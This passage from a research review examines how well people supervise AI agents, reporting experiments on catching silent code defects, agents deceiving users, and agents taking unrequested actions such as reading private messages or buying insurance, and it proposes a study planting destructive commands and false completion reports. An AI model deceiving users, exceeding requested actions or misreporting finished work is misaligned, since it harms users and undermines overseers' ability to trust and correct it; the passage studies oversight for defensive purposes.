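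The researchers' record of what people did shows why programming skill might help. People went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. People needed to understand the requirements to think of that test, and years of using agents might not have helped them do so.

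Feedback may matter more than the amount of experience. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed, and their success rate with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant, and they recognised more of the defects that their checks exposed. Some of the gain probably came from knowing that the tasks contained traps. Such feedback is rare at work, so a person could use agents for a year and get less of it than these participants got in one session.

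Another result suggests that people's caution fades quickly after they see an agent fail. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, people fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, it would usually affect experienced users of a reliable agent, because they will usually have just seen the agent succeed.

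Task expertise may also protect people better against an agent's bad results than against its bad behaviour while it works. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested how well people noticed agents deceiving them in nine scenarios. The researchers concluded that experts used their knowledge to judge the agent's output but trusted how it operated. An accountant might check every figure in an agent's report and never ask why the agent had sent the data to an outside address. People with bad past experiences of AI were just as overconfident as others, which is more evidence that people learn little from experience alone.

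In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people on an agent's actions rather than its finished work. In a simulated day, 113 people supervised 18 actions, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the requested ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

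A second group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Most of their rules (114 of 140) postponed the decision by having the agent ask each time, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

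None of these 113 people worked in the software industry, yet they refused a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's coding testers did. The tasks differ too much for this comparison between novices and programmers to show how experience affects supervision. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Some people may also have wanted an unrequested action, since 88% of those asked to approve each action individually let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

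### The skills that no test covers

An employer can't easily hire for these skills either. Verí's review lists what a person may have to do when supervising an agent:

- limit the task and the agent's permissions
- review the plan before the agent changes anything
- notice when new evidence makes the plan wrong
- decide whether to continue, narrow the task, return to an earlier state, start again or call in someone else
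- keep the review separate from whoever, or whatever, did the work
- stop parallel pieces of work from interfering with each other
- accept the work as finished only when there is evidence that the checks ran

Some existing tests cover parts of this list, but Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all of it. The developers' rules of thumb conflict with several items on the list. For instance, someone who assumes the agent kept to its plan is unlikely to notice that the plan no longer fits.

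No 2026 experiment appears to have planted harmful or mistaken actions in the middle of an agent's run and compared how well people with different experience or AI literacy stopped them. Anthropic could answer part of this question by repeating its test and recording how long each tester had used agents. A test with two equal groups, about 1,050 people in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points between them.

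A fuller study would measure experience from usage records instead of self-ratings, and would test everyone's AI knowledge and programming skill separately. Participants would then supervise recorded runs in a safe copy of a real project, as in a work-sample test. The researchers would plant a request for excessive permissions, a flaw in a plan, a destructive command and a false report of finished work. They would also include unusual but harmless actions to measure false alarms, and would count a catch only if it came before the damage. The study would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20 between experience and supervision skill.

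Such a comparison would not show that experience caused the difference, because careless supervisors may quit or lose their jobs before gaining much experience. Researchers could address this by randomly assigning beginners to three months of ordinary agent use, the same use with regular reports on the errors they missed, or no agent use. If only the group with reports improved, employers would have good reason to stop counting years of use as a qualification.
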